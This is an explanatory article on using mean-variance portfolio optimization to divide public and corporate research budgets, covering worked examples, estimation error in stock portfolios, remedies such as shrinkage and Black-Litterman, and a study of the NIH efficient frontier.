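# Mean-Variance Portfolio Optimization in Public and Corporate Research Planning

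## The mean-variance model and how research projects differ from stocks

Mean-variance portfolio optimization is a mathematical method for dividing money among investments with uncertain results. Harry Markowitz, an economist then at the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, set it out in *Portfolio Selection* (1952) as a rule for choosing stocks and other securities. He shared the 1990 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics for the work. The user forecasts each investment's average return, how far the return may stray from that average, and how strongly the investments' returns tend to rise and fall together. The method then finds the mix with the highest expected return at a given level of risk. According to *Markowitz Portfolio Construction at Seventy* (Boyd, Johansson and colleagues, 2024), it has become the dominant quantitative way to build investment portfolios.

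Research funders face a problem similar to that of stock investors. A health ministry or a drug company has a fixed budget and more proposals than it can pay for. Nobody knows which of them will work, and some will fail for the same reason. Analysts have therefore applied mean-variance optimization, or models derived from it, to medical research budgets, energy technologies, drug pipelines and vaccine candidates. But a stock investor can estimate the model's inputs from years of prices, while a research funder mostly has to guess them. The main question about any of these applications is how useful the optimized split is when its inputs are guesses.

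### The model

Markowitz proposed that investors treat expected return as a good thing and variance as a bad thing. He rejected the simpler rule of maximizing expected return alone because, under that rule, diversifying is never better than holding a single security. The investor puts all the money into the security with the highest expected return, and if two tie, any mix of them is as good as either alone. Markowitz thought it obvious that investors do diversify and are sensible to do so.

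The expected return of a project is the probability-weighted average of its possible benefits per unit of money spent. If a research programme yields a net benefit of either 30 or −10 for every 100 spent, at even odds, its expected return is 10. The variance is the average squared distance from the expected return. Both outcomes are 20 away, so the variance is 400. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 20, and is in the same units as the return. A less risky programme that yields 16 or −4 at even odds has an expected return of 6 and a standard deviation of 10.

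Covariance measures whether the returns of two programmes tend to deviate from their expected values in the same direction. It is the probability-weighted average, over all joint outcomes, of the product of the two deviations. Suppose the two programmes both do well or both do badly 60% of the time. The product is then +200 with probability 0.6 and −200 with probability 0.4, so the covariance is 40. Correlation rescales covariance to a number between −1 and 1 by dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations. Here the standard deviations are 20 and 10, so the correlation is 40/200, or 0.2.

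For any number of projects, write w for the list of budget shares, μ for the list of expected returns, and Σ for the covariance matrix, a table with each project's variance on the diagonal and each pair's covariance elsewhere. The funder picks the shares that

maximize w′μ − (λ/2) w′Σw, with w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1.

The term w′μ is the expected return of the whole portfolio, which is just the average of the projects' expected returns with the shares as weights. The term w′Σw is the portfolio's variance. For two projects it comes to

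w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + 2w₁w₂ρσ₁σ₂,

where σ is a standard deviation and ρ the correlation. The number λ is the funder's risk aversion: at a given λ, the funder will give up λ/2 units of expected return to get rid of one unit of variance. Boyd and colleagues write γ for λ/2 and point out that it is hard to interpret. A ceiling on the standard deviation, which is another way to set up the same problem, has a plainer meaning.

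The solutions for all values of λ from zero upward form the efficient frontier, the set of portfolios with the highest expected return at each level of risk. The funder has to choose a point on the frontier, because data about the projects can't determine that choice.

The problem has an exact solution, w = (1/λ) Σ⁻¹(μ + ν**1**), where **1** is a list of ones and ν is whatever number makes the shares sum to one. Because the formula uses the inverse of Σ, small errors in the inputs can change the shares greatly when two projects are close copies of each other. The formula can also produce negative shares. In finance, a negative share means selling a stock short, but a research project can't be sold short. Markowitz ruled out negative shares from the start. With that restriction the formula no longer holds in general, but a computer can solve the problem quickly.

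### Two programmes worked through

If a share w of the budget goes to the riskier of the two programmes above, the expected return is 6 + 4w and the variance is 420w² − 120w + 100. The variance is lowest at w = 1/7, so the minimum-variance mix puts about 14% of the budget in the riskier programme. This mix has an expected return of about 6.6 and a standard deviation of about 9.6, which makes it slightly safer than spending the whole budget on the less risky programme, whose standard deviation is 10.

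A funder who starts with everything in the safer programme can move past the minimum-variance mix and put 29% in the riskier one. The standard deviation is then exactly 10 again, but the expected return has risen from 6 to 7.1. Any portfolio with less than 14% in the riskier programme is off the efficient frontier, because the minimum-variance mix has a higher expected return and a lower variance. Every split from 14% upward is efficient, and the best one for the funder depends on λ.

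| Risk aversion λ | Share in riskier programme | Expected return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 14% | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| 0.1 | 24% | 7.0 | 9.8 |
| 0.05 | 33% | 7.3 | 10.3 |
| 0.02 | 62% | 8.5 | 13.7 |
| 0.011 or less | 100% | 10.0 | 20.0 |

The minimum-variance mix also depends heavily on the correlation, with 20% in the riskier programme at zero correlation and none at 0.5. Juárez-Luna (2019), in *Power generation portfolios*, derives the minimum-variance shares for up to five electricity technologies by assuming that all covariances are zero, which makes the safest mix always safer than its safest technology. Juárez-Luna justifies the assumption by arguing that published covariances between technologies are below one in absolute value, so the covariance terms should be small. This argument is weak because a portfolio of n projects has n variances but n(n − 1) covariance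 terms, so the covariances soon outweigh the variances as n grows.

Suppose a planner spreads a budget equally over projects that each have a standard deviation of 20, with a correlation of 0.2 between every pair. Ten projects bring the portfolio's standard deviation down to 10.6, a hundred bring it to 9.1, and no number of projects will bring it below 8.9. With zero correlation, a hundred projects would bring it to 2. Markowitz (1976), in *Markowitz Revisited*, called this limit the "law of the average covariance". He had made the same point in 1952, when he observed that sixty railway securities are less diversified than the same money spread across railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing, since firms in one industry tend to do badly in the same years. Research projects can likewise share a common factor, such as a theory of a disease on which sixty projects all depend.

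### Projects that succeed or fail

Stock returns can take almost any value. For a research project it is often closer to the truth to write down two outcomes: a benefit B with probability p, and nothing otherwise. The expected benefit is pB. The average of the squared benefit is pB², and subtracting the square of the expected benefit leaves a variance of

B²p(1 − p).

For a fixed B, the variance peaks at even odds, so a near-certain project and a near-hopeless one both have low variance. But funders rarely compare projects with the same B. They usually choose between a likely modest gain and an unlikely large one. If the expected benefit is held at 10, the standard deviation is 10√((1 − p)/p), which is 10 at even odds, 30 at one chance in ten and almost 100 at one chance in a hundred. A funder who applies the mean-variance rule with any noticeable λ will therefore put very little money into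 long shots, even when their expected benefit matches that of the other projects.

The covariance of two such projects depends on one further number, the chance p₁₂ that both succeed:

covariance = B₁B₂(p₁₂ − p₁p₂).

Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)), and the benefits cancel. Suppose two projects each have a 20% chance of success. If they are independent, both succeed 4% of the time. If both succeed 10% of the time, the correlation is 0.375. In that case, learning that the first project had worked would raise the second one's chance from 20% to 50%, and an expert may find this form easier to think about.

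Correlations between success-or-failure projects also have limits that correlations between stocks lack. Two projects cannot both succeed more often than the less likely one succeeds. If their chances of success are 50% and 10%, their correlation cannot exceed 0.33, so an estimate of 0.5 would be mathematically impossible.

### Two reasons to spread the money

So far, the only reason given to diversify has been risk aversion, which leads the funder to accept a lower expected benefit for a narrower spread of outcomes. That reason disappears if λ is zero. Another reason, often confused with risk aversion, is that a second success frequently adds less benefit than the first, as when one working vaccine makes another less needed. This diminishing value of success is a reason to spread money even if the funder does not mind risk at all. In *Integrating uncertainty into public energy research and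 development decisions*, Díaz Anadón, Baker and Bosetti distinguish risk aversion, which is part of the decision maker's preferences, from factors such as competition between technologies, which are part of the problem itself.

The founding text on the diminishing value of success is *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), which also came from RAND, only a few years after Markowitz's. Nelson asked when the US Air Force should pay for several competing designs of the same weapon. He concluded that it should when the technical advance is large, nobody can tell which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the complete system.

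Richard Nelson followed the memorandum with a journal article in 1961, and Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, goes through its main example. The Air Force wants one new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 0.4 probability of turning out well, in which case finishing the aircraft takes another $50 million and 20 months, and a 0.6 probability of turning out badly, in which case finishing takes another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected total is $90 million and 58 months. With two prototypes built in parallel and only the better one finished, it is $88 million and 50.8 months. The second prototype saves more than it costs, and the calculation assumes no aversion to risk. If each month of delay costs a further $1 million, three prototypes give the lowest expected cost.

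Scherer adds an option that Nelson left out, in which the Air Force builds one prototype, evaluates it, and pays for another only if the first is poor. With up to three prototypes built in sequence, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. One benefit of parallel projects is therefore speed, so a funder in no hurry has less reason to start them all at once.

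Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, turned the idea into a general model. Two teams work on the same problem, and society is risk-neutral and uses only the better result. If the teams can make their approaches less similar without harming either one's prospects, society always gains. For example, if each project either succeeds or fails, the first success is worth 100 and a second adds nothing, the expected benefit is 100 × (p₁ + p₂ − p₁₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the projects' chances of success and p₁₂ is the chance that both succeed. When each project has a 20% chance of success, the expected benefit is 20 if the teams copy each other and so succeed or fail together, 30 if the chance of joint success is 10%, 36 if their approaches are independent, and 40 if they can never both succeed. The last case is plausible because, as Dasgupta and Maskin observe,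 in basic research there is sometimes only one right route, and nobody knows in advance which.

So correlation changes the expected benefit, but the mean-variance formula includes correlation only in the variance. A funder who adds up the two projects' expected benefits will get 40 in all of these cases.

The funder can't reliably correct for this by raising λ, and sometimes doing so favors the worse option. The copied pair pays 100 with probability 0.2, a variance of 1,600. The independent pair pays 100 with probability 0.36, a variance of 2,304. The independent pair costs the same and pays the same prize more often, so any rational funder would choose it. Yet a funder who scores each pair by expected benefit minus (λ/2) times variance will prefer the copies once λ exceeds about 0.045, which is lower than the value in the middle row of the table above.

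Variance is a flawed measure of risk because it penalizes unexpectedly high returns as heavily as unexpectedly low ones. Boyd and colleagues accept this objection but respond that if returns follow a bell curve, the mean-variance objective matches the expected utility of an investor who always prefers more to less. They also report that the method does very well on practical investment problems, even though real returns have fatter tails than a bell curve. Their evidence comes from securities, however, and their response probably does not carry over to research projects, whose payoffs are much more lopsided. Scherer cites studies in which the top tenth of innovations accounted for between 48% and 93% of all the profits in the sample.

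Private competition doesn't solve the problem either. Dasgupta and Maskin find that rival firms choose projects that are too alike, because each firm wants to be the one that succeeds, while society only needs one of them to succeed. This gives public funders some reason to pay for approaches that companies aren't pursuing.

### What stocks have and research lacks

An investor can normally hold something close to a riskless asset, such as short-term government debt. *The Markowitz Category* (2016), a mathematical treatment of the theory, gives the general result that, with a riskless asset, the risk-minimizing portfolios form a space of at most two dimensions that includes the riskless asset itself. Everyone should therefore hold the same basket of risky assets and differ only in how much money they put into it. If funders of the two programmes above could also lend and borrow at a sure return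 of 2, they would all split their risky money one third to two thirds, and λ would affect only how much money went into the basket. Without the riskless asset, the right split runs from 14% to 100% depending on λ. A research funder has no riskless asset, because even money in the bank contributes to the funder's mission only through future research, which is also uncertain.

The model also assumes that the return per dollar stays the same however much is invested. That is reasonable for an ordinary investor buying shares in a large company. In research, the first money tends to go to the best teams and ideas and later money to weaker ones, and extra money often changes the probability of success but not the size of the prize. When returns fall in this way, splitting the budget can be best even for a funder with no risk aversion. For example, if one programme produces a benefit of 10√w from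 a share w of the budget and the other produces 6√(1 − w) from the rest, the best split is 74% to 26%. The total benefit is then 11.7, compared with 10 from putting everything in the stronger programme. A funder who ignores falling returns and raises λ until the portfolio looks sensible is using risk aversion to stand in for them.

Stock holdings are also divisible. An investor can put 14% of a fund into a company, but carrying out only 14% of a clinical trial may produce nothing of value.

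A stock's return is measured in money, but it is less clear what counts as a "return" on research. Wallace and Rafols (2015), in *Research Portfolio Analysis in Science Policy*, argue that measuring public research purely in money is neither possible, because its effects are too uncertain, nor desirable, because it cuts short public debate about which outcomes matter. They conclude that simply transferring the portfolio idea from finance or corporate research to public science is problematic, and would rather use portfolios to compare a funder's actual spread of projects with its stated mission. Their objection is strong against using any single number for μ, but weaker when a funder has already chosen one outcome, such as deaths averted, and wants to know how to divide a budget to achieve it.

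The largest difference is that research projects, unlike stocks, have no price histories. Markowitz split portfolio choice into two stages, forming beliefs about returns and then choosing a portfolio based on them, and his article dealt only with the second. For the first, he suggested starting from observed past returns and adjusting the figures using the judgment of practical people. A research programme that nobody has run before has no past returns, so judgment has to supply all of μ and Σ. For twenty success-or-failure projects, that means estimating twenty probabilities, twenty benefits, and how likely each of the 190 pairs is to succeed together.

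## Stock portfolios: what happens when the inputs are estimated

Stock investors have the price histories that research funders lack, so stocks are the most favorable test of mean-variance optimization. The model requires estimates of expected returns and covariances, and the gap between these estimates and the true values is called estimation error. Even with decades of monthly returns, this error can cancel out everything an investor gains by optimizing.

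### How far a wrong guess moves the budget

In the two-programme example, a funder with λ = 0.02 puts 62% of the budget in the riskier programme, whose expected return is 10. If the funder estimates that return as 8, the share drops to 38%, and if the estimate is 12, the share rises to 86%. A funder who gets the returns right but estimates the correlation as 0.8 instead of 0.2 puts 78% in the riskier programme.

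An error of e in the expected return moves the share by e/(λV), where V is the variance of the difference between the two programmes' returns. Here V is 420 and λV is 8.4, so an error of 2 moves the share by 24 percentage points. V shrinks as the correlation rises, because the programmes become closer substitutes. At a correlation of 0.8, V is 180 and the same error moves the share by 56 points.

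DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, give an extreme example of estimation error. Two assets each have an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, with a correlation of 0.99, so the right split is half and half. If an investor estimates the first asset's expected return at 9%, the calculated split becomes 635% in that asset and −535% in the other. A research funder, which cannot hold negative shares, would put everything in the first.

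However, large swings in the shares do not always make a portfolio much worse. *Error Maximization*, a chapter for investment practitioners, calls it a fallacy that optimized portfolios are hypersensitive to input errors, although it accepts that optimization puts too much money into assets with overestimated returns. In the example of the two near-identical assets, holding only the first instead of half of each leaves the true expected return unchanged and raises the standard deviation from 19.95% to 20%.

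The two research programmes are less alike, so mistakes lower the score more. The right split scores 6.61 on the mean-variance objective with the true inputs. Guessing a return of 8 or 12 leads to a split that scores 6.37, a loss of 0.24, and the mistaken correlation leads to a loss of 0.11. An equal split, which uses no estimates, loses only 0.06. To beat it, the funder's guess has to be within 1 of the true return. Reaching that precision from past results would take about 400 comparable programmes, since the standard error of an average of n results is 20/√n.

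The equal split does well here because the right share is close to half. At λ = 0.01 the right share is 100%, and the equal split loses 0.73, more than the 0.46 lost by guessing 8. Equal weights are therefore a poor choice when one option is much better than the rest and the funder can tell to some extent which one it is.

### Why overestimated assets get the most money

High and low guesses tend to offset each other in an equal split, but not in an optimized portfolio. Suppose ten programmes all have a true expected return of 10, and an expert's guesses scatter around 10 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4. On average, a funder who backs the programme with the highest guess will expect about 16 and get 10. With forty programmes, the highest guess averages almost 19. Risk is underestimated in a similar way, because optimization puts extra money into assets whose variances and correlations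 are estimated too low. Finance writers call this error maximization.

Broadie (1993), in *Computing Efficient Frontiers using Estimated Parameters*, used simulation to measure the effect of estimating the inputs and distinguished three frontiers. The true frontier is computed from the true inputs. The estimated frontier is computed from the investor's estimates and is the only one the investor can see. The actual frontier gives the true expected return and risk of the portfolios the investor picks from the estimated frontier.

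The simulation had five securities with true expected returns between 0.6% and 2.2% a month. Broadie drew 24 months of random returns, estimated all the inputs from them, and optimized. In one draw, the third security had a true expected return of 1.4% but a sample average of 4.2%. An investor seeking the highest estimated return would have put everything into it. That portfolio had the lowest true expected return of any on the actual frontier. The estimated minimum-variance portfolio, which does not depend on expected returns, was close to the true one.

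Investors overestimate their portfolio's return by more when they have more securities to choose from. Broadie gave the investor 48 months of data and also halved the errors in the estimated returns. Even so, at one moderate level of risk aversion, the investor would overestimate the portfolio's return by an average of 4.7 percentage points a year with five securities and 10.6 points with forty. The best security's true expected return was only 26.4% a year.

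### Why decades of data are not enough

If a stock's annual returns have a standard deviation of 20%, the standard error of its average return is 4 percentage points after 25 years and still 2 points after a century. Daily prices do not reduce this error, because the growth rate over a period depends only on the first and last prices. Investors can estimate variances and correlations much more precisely, because daily data improve those estimates.

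Broadie worked out how long it would take to tell two securities apart. One has an expected return of 1.5% a month and the other 1.0%, both have a standard deviation of 7%, and their correlation is 0.5. To have a 90% chance of ranking them correctly, an investor needs

(1.28 × 7 / 0.5)² ≈ 321 months,

or almost 27 years, even though one return is half as large again as the other. With standard deviations of 7% and 6%, less than five years of data would be enough to tell which is riskier.

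Using older data brings another problem, since the true values of the inputs may have changed. Broadie tested US stocks, bonds and Treasury bills from 1926 to 1988 and found strong evidence of such changes in data covering more than 30 years.

The same calculation applies to projects that succeed or fail. If projects are independent, a funder needs about 41 completed projects in each of two fields to have a 90% chance of telling a field with a 20% success rate from one with 10%. Some funders of routine research may have such records, but a funder of a new line of research will not.

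In 1993, Vijay Chopra and William Ziemba compared the losses caused by errors in different inputs, using monthly returns from the 1980s for ten stocks in the Dow Jones Industrial Average. They altered the inputs and calculated how much sure return an investor would lose by holding the wrong portfolio. Errors in expected returns caused over ten times the loss from errors of the same relative size in variances, and over twenty times the loss from such errors in covariances. *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio* (2026) describes the greater damage from errors in expected returns as a central finding of the later literature.

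The two-programme example gives the same ranking. Overstating the riskier programme's expected return by 20% causes a loss of 0.24, compared with 0.04 for its variance and almost nothing for the covariance. But this ranking assumes the same percentage error in every input. A stock investor has good data on correlations, while a research funder could easily guess a correlation of 0.2 when the true value is 0.8. The funder would then also underestimate risk. The portfolio of a hundred projects described earlier would have a standard deviation of 17.9 instead of the expected 9.1.

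### Optimized against equal-weight portfolios

*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), the published version of *1/N*, is the best-known test of whether optimization works despite these errors. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared the equal-weight portfolio, which gives each of N assets the share 1/N, with fourteen optimizing models, most of them designed to reduce estimation error. They used seven datasets, which covered US sectors and industries, international stock indexes, and portfolios sorted by company characteristics.

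For each month, the researchers estimated the inputs from the previous 120 months, calculated the weights, and recorded the return in the following month. Their main measure was the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the riskless rate divided by the standard deviation.

| Monthly Sharpe ratio | US sectors | International indexes |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized with hindsight | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.13 |
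| Optimized on the previous 120 months | 0.08 | −0.07 |

For US sectors, optimizing with perfectly known inputs would have doubled the Sharpe ratio of an equally weighted portfolio, but optimizing with estimated inputs cut it by more than half. The plain optimizer's weight on one international index ranged from below −80,000% to above 80,000%. None of the fourteen models consistently beat equal weights. The models that came closest mostly ignored expected returns and relied on covariances, often with limits on the weights.

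DeMiguel and colleagues also derived how much data the plain method needs. If the covariances are known and only the expected returns have to be estimated, optimizing gives better results on average once the number of months exceeds

N / (S² − E²),

where S is the true monthly Sharpe ratio of the best possible portfolio and E that of the equal-weight one. Each extra asset adds another return to estimate, and the denominator measures how much there is to gain. For values typical of US stocks, S = 0.15 and E = 0.12, the formula gives about 3,100 months for 25 assets, or more than 250 years. Fifty assets need twice as long. Having to estimate the covariances as well adds to these figures.

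The requirement falls sharply when there is more to gain from optimizing. With S = 0.40 and E = 0.20, 25 assets need only about 208 months. The result is therefore a stronger argument against optimizing over many similar options than against optimizing over a few very different ones.

### Replies and newer tests

In "In Defense of Optimization" (2010), Mark Kritzman and colleagues objected that the result depended on short samples and poor estimates. Ten years of returns is a weak basis for forecasting a stock's expected return, and an investor with better forecasts should do better. In *Simple Dynamic Stock/Bond/Gold Portfolios* (2026), for example, a Markowitz portfolio of three assets that used a return forecast reached a Sharpe ratio of 1.08 after trading costs. The best of seven risk-based alternatives reached 0.85, even with their settings chosen in hindsight.

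The number and kind of options also affect how well optimization works. Platanakis, Sutcliffe and Ye (2020), in *Horses for Courses*, found that mean-variance optimization does better than equal weights for dividing money among asset classes, but worse for dividing it among the stocks within a class. The best combination was to optimize across classes and use equal weights within them. A research funder could similarly optimize across a few broad fields and divide each field's money equally among the projects that pass review.

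*Mean-Variance versus Naïve Diversification* (Yan and Zhang, 2017) offers another reply. It shows that equal weights approach the efficient portfolio when no asset is mispriced, meaning that none offers more or less return than its risk justifies. When some assets are mispriced, optimization can beat equal weights even with many assets. The possibility of mispricing is probably the best argument for optimizing research budgets. In the stock market, investors bid up the price of an unusually good company until its expected return is ordinary. Nothing similar happens to a neglected research programme, so expected returns per dollar could differ much more than they do among stocks. These differences help only a funder who can identify the better programmes.

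Equal weights can also be justified in theory. Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, prove that they become optimal as the number of assets grows, if the assets share one common factor and their other risks diversify away. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, state that equal weights have minimum variance exactly when every row of the covariance matrix has the same sum. In the two-programme example the rows sum to 440 and 140, so the condition fails. A funder who doesn't know which projects are riskier or more correlated than others would guess a matrix that meets the condition, and could use equal weights without optimizing.

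Tests from 2026 have not settled the matter. *Semivariance and Semivolatility in Portfolio Selection* (2026) again found no significant advantage over equal weights, using Dow Jones and Nasdaq-100 stocks. In *Active Portfolio Management in Concentrated Equity Markets*, Ceco, Shi and Wong (2026) point out that an equal-weight portfolio lags the market portfolio when a few large companies outperform the rest. Their strategy of shifting money between the two earned more than either from 1995 to 2024, after costs. Chance also makes the methods hard to rank. *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026) compared methods over 348 months and still could not detect differences in annual Sharpe ratio smaller than roughly 0.1 to 0.15.

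### Remedies, and whether they work without data

Shrinkage pulls each estimate toward a common value. The new estimate is (1 − φ) times the old one plus φ times the common value, with φ between 0 and 1. If half of the apparent difference between two programmes is noise, φ is ½, and with a common value of 8, guesses of 10 and 6 become 9 and 7. Investors calculate φ from the length and scatter of the return history. A funder without such a history has to judge φ, perhaps from how accurate the same experts' earlier forecasts were. In the tests by DeMiguel and colleagues, a standard rule gave values of φ between 0.31 and 0.66, and shrinkage improved the results only slightly.

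Investors can shrink covariances in the same way, or shrink the portfolio weights toward equal weights. Tu and Zhou tried shrinking the weights in 2011, and Feng and colleagues report that this mixture of estimated and equal weights performs better on new data. Yuan and Zhou also find that such a mixture can beat equal weights alone when there are few assets.

Bayesian methods start from a prior belief about the inputs and revise it according to the strength of the evidence. An uninformative prior only multiplies the covariance matrix by 1 + 1/M after M months, an increase of less than 1% at 120 months. The Black-Litterman model, which Fischer Black and Robert Litterman developed at Goldman Sachs around 1990, takes its prior from the market. The investor first calculates the expected returns that would make the market's current weights optimal, then states views, such as that one asset will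 beat another by 4 percentage points, and how confident they are in each. The model averages the market-implied returns with the views, giving more weight to the more confident views. It then optimizes using the combined returns, so an investor with no views holds the market portfolio.

A research funder could start from an equal split instead. In the two-programme example, that split is optimal if the riskier programme's expected return is 3 higher than the safer one's. If the funder estimates the difference at 4 and is equally confident in both figures, the model uses 3.5, and the riskier programme gets 56%. The method needs no historical data, but a good reference portfolio is itself informative. Market weights reflect the judgment of many investors with money at stake, while a ministry's current budget may mostly reflect last year's budget. Caution also reduces performance when the forecasts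 are good. In the test with stocks, bonds and gold, Black-Litterman used the same return forecast as the Markowitz portfolio but reached a Sharpe ratio of only 0.77.

The simplest remedy is to limit the weights. Banning negative shares reduces the 635% in the earlier example to 100%, and setting a minimum share for every project prevents extreme concentration. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) cites a proof by Jagannathan and Ma that such limits have the same effect on a minimum-variance portfolio as shrinking the covariances of the assets at the limit. One of the better performers in the tests by DeMiguel and colleagues minimized variance while giving every asset at least half the share it would have in an equally weighted portfolio. A funder can set such a minimum by judgment.

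In resampling, which Richard Michaud promoted in the 1990s, the investor simulates many alternative return histories, optimizes for each, and averages the weights. A funder could instead draw the inputs from an expert's range. If the riskier programme's expected return is equally likely to be 8 or 12, the average best share is 62%, the same as for an expected return of 10, because equal errors in either direction move the share by equal amounts until it hits a limit. If the expected return is equally likely to be 6 or 14, the best shares are 14% and 100%, and the average falls to 57% because the higher share is capped.

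Robust optimization chooses the portfolio that does best under the worst inputs the investor considers plausible. In a simple version, a funder who guesses that the riskier programme will return 10, but thinks it could return 2 less, plans for 8. Other versions assume the worst errors fall on the largest holdings, which penalizes concentration. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* cites a 2012 proof that one such portfolio converges to equal weights as the range of plausible inputs grows. DeMiguel and colleagues describe another that converges to minimum variance, so the portfolio depends partly on the range the funder chooses. In *Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization* (2026), which tested 476 assets from 2021 to 2025, a moderate robustness setting gave the best risk-adjusted results among the regularly rebalanced portfolios, and the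 strongest setting gave nearly equal weights.

The table applies the remedies to the two-programme example at λ = 0.02. The guesses are for the riskier programme's expected return.

| Method | Share if guess is 8 | Share if guess is 10 | Share if guess is 12 | What the funder must judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain optimization | 38% | 62% | 86% | The inputs only |
| Shrinking returns halfway to their average | 26% | 38% | 50% | How much of the difference is noise |
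| Black-Litterman from an equal split | 44% | 56% | 68% | Reference split and confidence |
| Minimum of 25% each | 38% | 62% | 75% | The minimum |
| Resampling with errors of ±4 | 43% | 57% | 69% | Size of likely errors |
| Planning for 2 below the guess | 14% | 38% | 62% | Worst plausible error |

Shrinkage, Black-Litterman and resampling roughly halve the effect of a wrong estimate on the allocation. Planning for the worst case moves money to the safer programme but leaves the allocation just as sensitive to the estimate.

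Investors and funders can apply all of these methods using judgment alone, but they need a return history to calculate the right amount of shrinkage from data or to test which remedy works best. An investor can try a method on hundreds of past months of returns, while a funder may wait a decade to see one set of results.

A funder can still estimate how overoptimistic the forecast for an optimized budget is likely to be by adapting a correction that Broadie proposed for stocks. The funder treats the original guesses as true, adds random errors of a plausible size, and optimizes using the altered guesses. The funder then calculates the resulting portfolio's return twice, once from the altered guesses and once from the original ones. After repeating this many times, the funder subtracts the average difference from the forecast. This corrects only for random errors, so it will not detect that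 all the experts are too hopeful about the same field.

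## The US National Institutes of Health: a frontier from mortality data

A few research funders have decades of results, although turning those results into returns requires strong assumptions. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, has budget records going back to the 1960s, and the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention record the causes of American deaths. In *Estimating the NIH Efficient Frontier*, Bisias, Lo and Watkins (2012) used both sets of records to calculate an efficient frontier for the NIH budget. As far as they knew, nobody had done this before with real data on medical research funding.

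The *Harvard Gazette* article "Thinking about health as an investor might" (2012) traces the idea to James Watkins, a trauma surgeon who wondered, while waiting for patients' test results, where an extra tax dollar would save the most lives. He recognized this as a portfolio problem and contacted Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, who worked on it with his doctoral student Dimitrios Bisias.

### How the researchers built a return

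NIH has 27 institutes and centers. The researchers used the ten with a clear link to particular diseases, which received $21 billion in 2005, or 74% of NIH funding. Their main results cover seven disease groups: cancer; heart, lung and blood disease; digestive, kidney and hormonal disease; the nervous system and senses; mental health and addiction; infectious disease other than HIV; and child health, including congenital conditions.

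They measured benefit by the fall in years of life lost. If a life table gives a 60-year-old another 22 years, a death at 60 counts as 22 years lost. The researchers added up these years for each disease group from 1979 to 2007 and adjusted the totals for population growth. The return on research was then

(fall in years of life lost over five years × GDP per person) / research funding q years earlier.

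The dollar benefit is the reduction in years of life lost multiplied by GDP per person. Suppose a disease group received $1 billion, and ten years later its years of life lost fell by 100,000 over a five-year period. With GDP per person at $30,000, the benefit is $3 billion and the return is 3.

The lag q allows for the time research takes to reach patients. Earlier studies had put it at 17 to 20 years, but the mortality data covered only 29 years, so the researchers considered lags of 9 to 16 years. For each group, they regressed the five-year fall on earlier funding and real income, and kept the lag with the highest R², the share of the variation the regression accounts for.

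Heart, lung and blood disease got a lag of 16 years and mental health got 9, the longest and shortest the procedure allowed, so lags outside this range might have fitted even better. The same caveat applies to the Harvard Gazette's report that mental health research might bring the quickest benefit. A longer lag also raises the calculated return, because NIH budgets grew over the period and the calculation divides by an earlier, smaller budget. If a budget grows by 3% a year, using a lag of 16 years instead of 9 raises the calculated return by 23%.

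### The frontier

Average returns for 1980 to 2003 ran from −1.7 for the nervous system to 9.8 for heart, lung and blood disease. Infectious disease and the digestive, kidney and hormonal group also had negative averages. Standard deviations ranged from 0.3 for mental health to 3.8 for child health.

Bisias and colleagues entered these figures in the standard mean-variance objective and compared the resulting portfolios with NIH's average allocation for 1996 to 2005. In the table, risk means standard deviation, and some rows do not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

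| Portfolio | Mental health | Nervous system | Cancer | Heart, lung, blood | Child health | Expected return vs actual | Risk vs actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum variance | 58% | 25% | 16% | 0 | 0 | about −120% | lowest |
| A quarter of the way up | 41% | 0 | 33% | 13% | 13% | +26% | −28% |
| Midpoint | 0 | 0 | 42% | 32% | 27% | +172% | +27% |
| Three quarters of the way up | 0 | 0 | 9% | 55% | 36% | +318% | +148% |
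| Maximum return | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | about +460% | highest |

The expected returns of the three middle portfolios rise in equal steps of 146 percentage points, and extending those steps gives the figures for the first and last rows. Since heart, lung and blood disease alone returns 9.8, the actual allocation must return about 1.7 and the minimum-variance mix about −0.3. Taken literally, these figures mean that the safest way to spend the NIH budget increases years of life lost. This can happen because variance measures only how steady a return is, and the nervous-system group got worse fairly steadily.

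None of these portfolios includes any money for infectious disease or for digestive, kidney and hormonal disease. The researchers call such zero allocations extreme and impractical.

"Estimating the NIH Efficient Frontier" suggests that NIH could raise its expected return by 89% to 119% without taking more risk, or cut risk by 22% to 35% without lowering expected return. The Harvard Gazette reported that reallocation could reduce years of life lost by 28% to 89%, but those percentages are gains in return per unit of risk. The 28% figure is for a portfolio with the same expected return as the actual budget and 22% less risk, so that portfolio would save no additional years of life on average.

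The actual allocation also had 17% less risk than an equal split, at a similar expected return. Bisias and colleagues suggest that NIH may be actively managing its research risk. A simpler possible explanation is that child health is the most volatile group, so a budget that gives it less than a seventh of the money will tend to look safer than an equal split.

### Staying close to the current budget

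In a second version of the model, the researchers subtracted a penalty for departing from the current allocation. A common form is a constant κ times the sum of the squared differences between the new and current shares. This penalty is tiny for the first percentage point moved and then grows quickly, so taking a little money from several groups incurs a smaller penalty than taking it all from one.

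In the two-programme example, a funder with λ = 0.01 puts the whole budget in the riskier programme. If the current budget is split evenly and κ is 1.05, the best share for the riskier programme drops to 80%.

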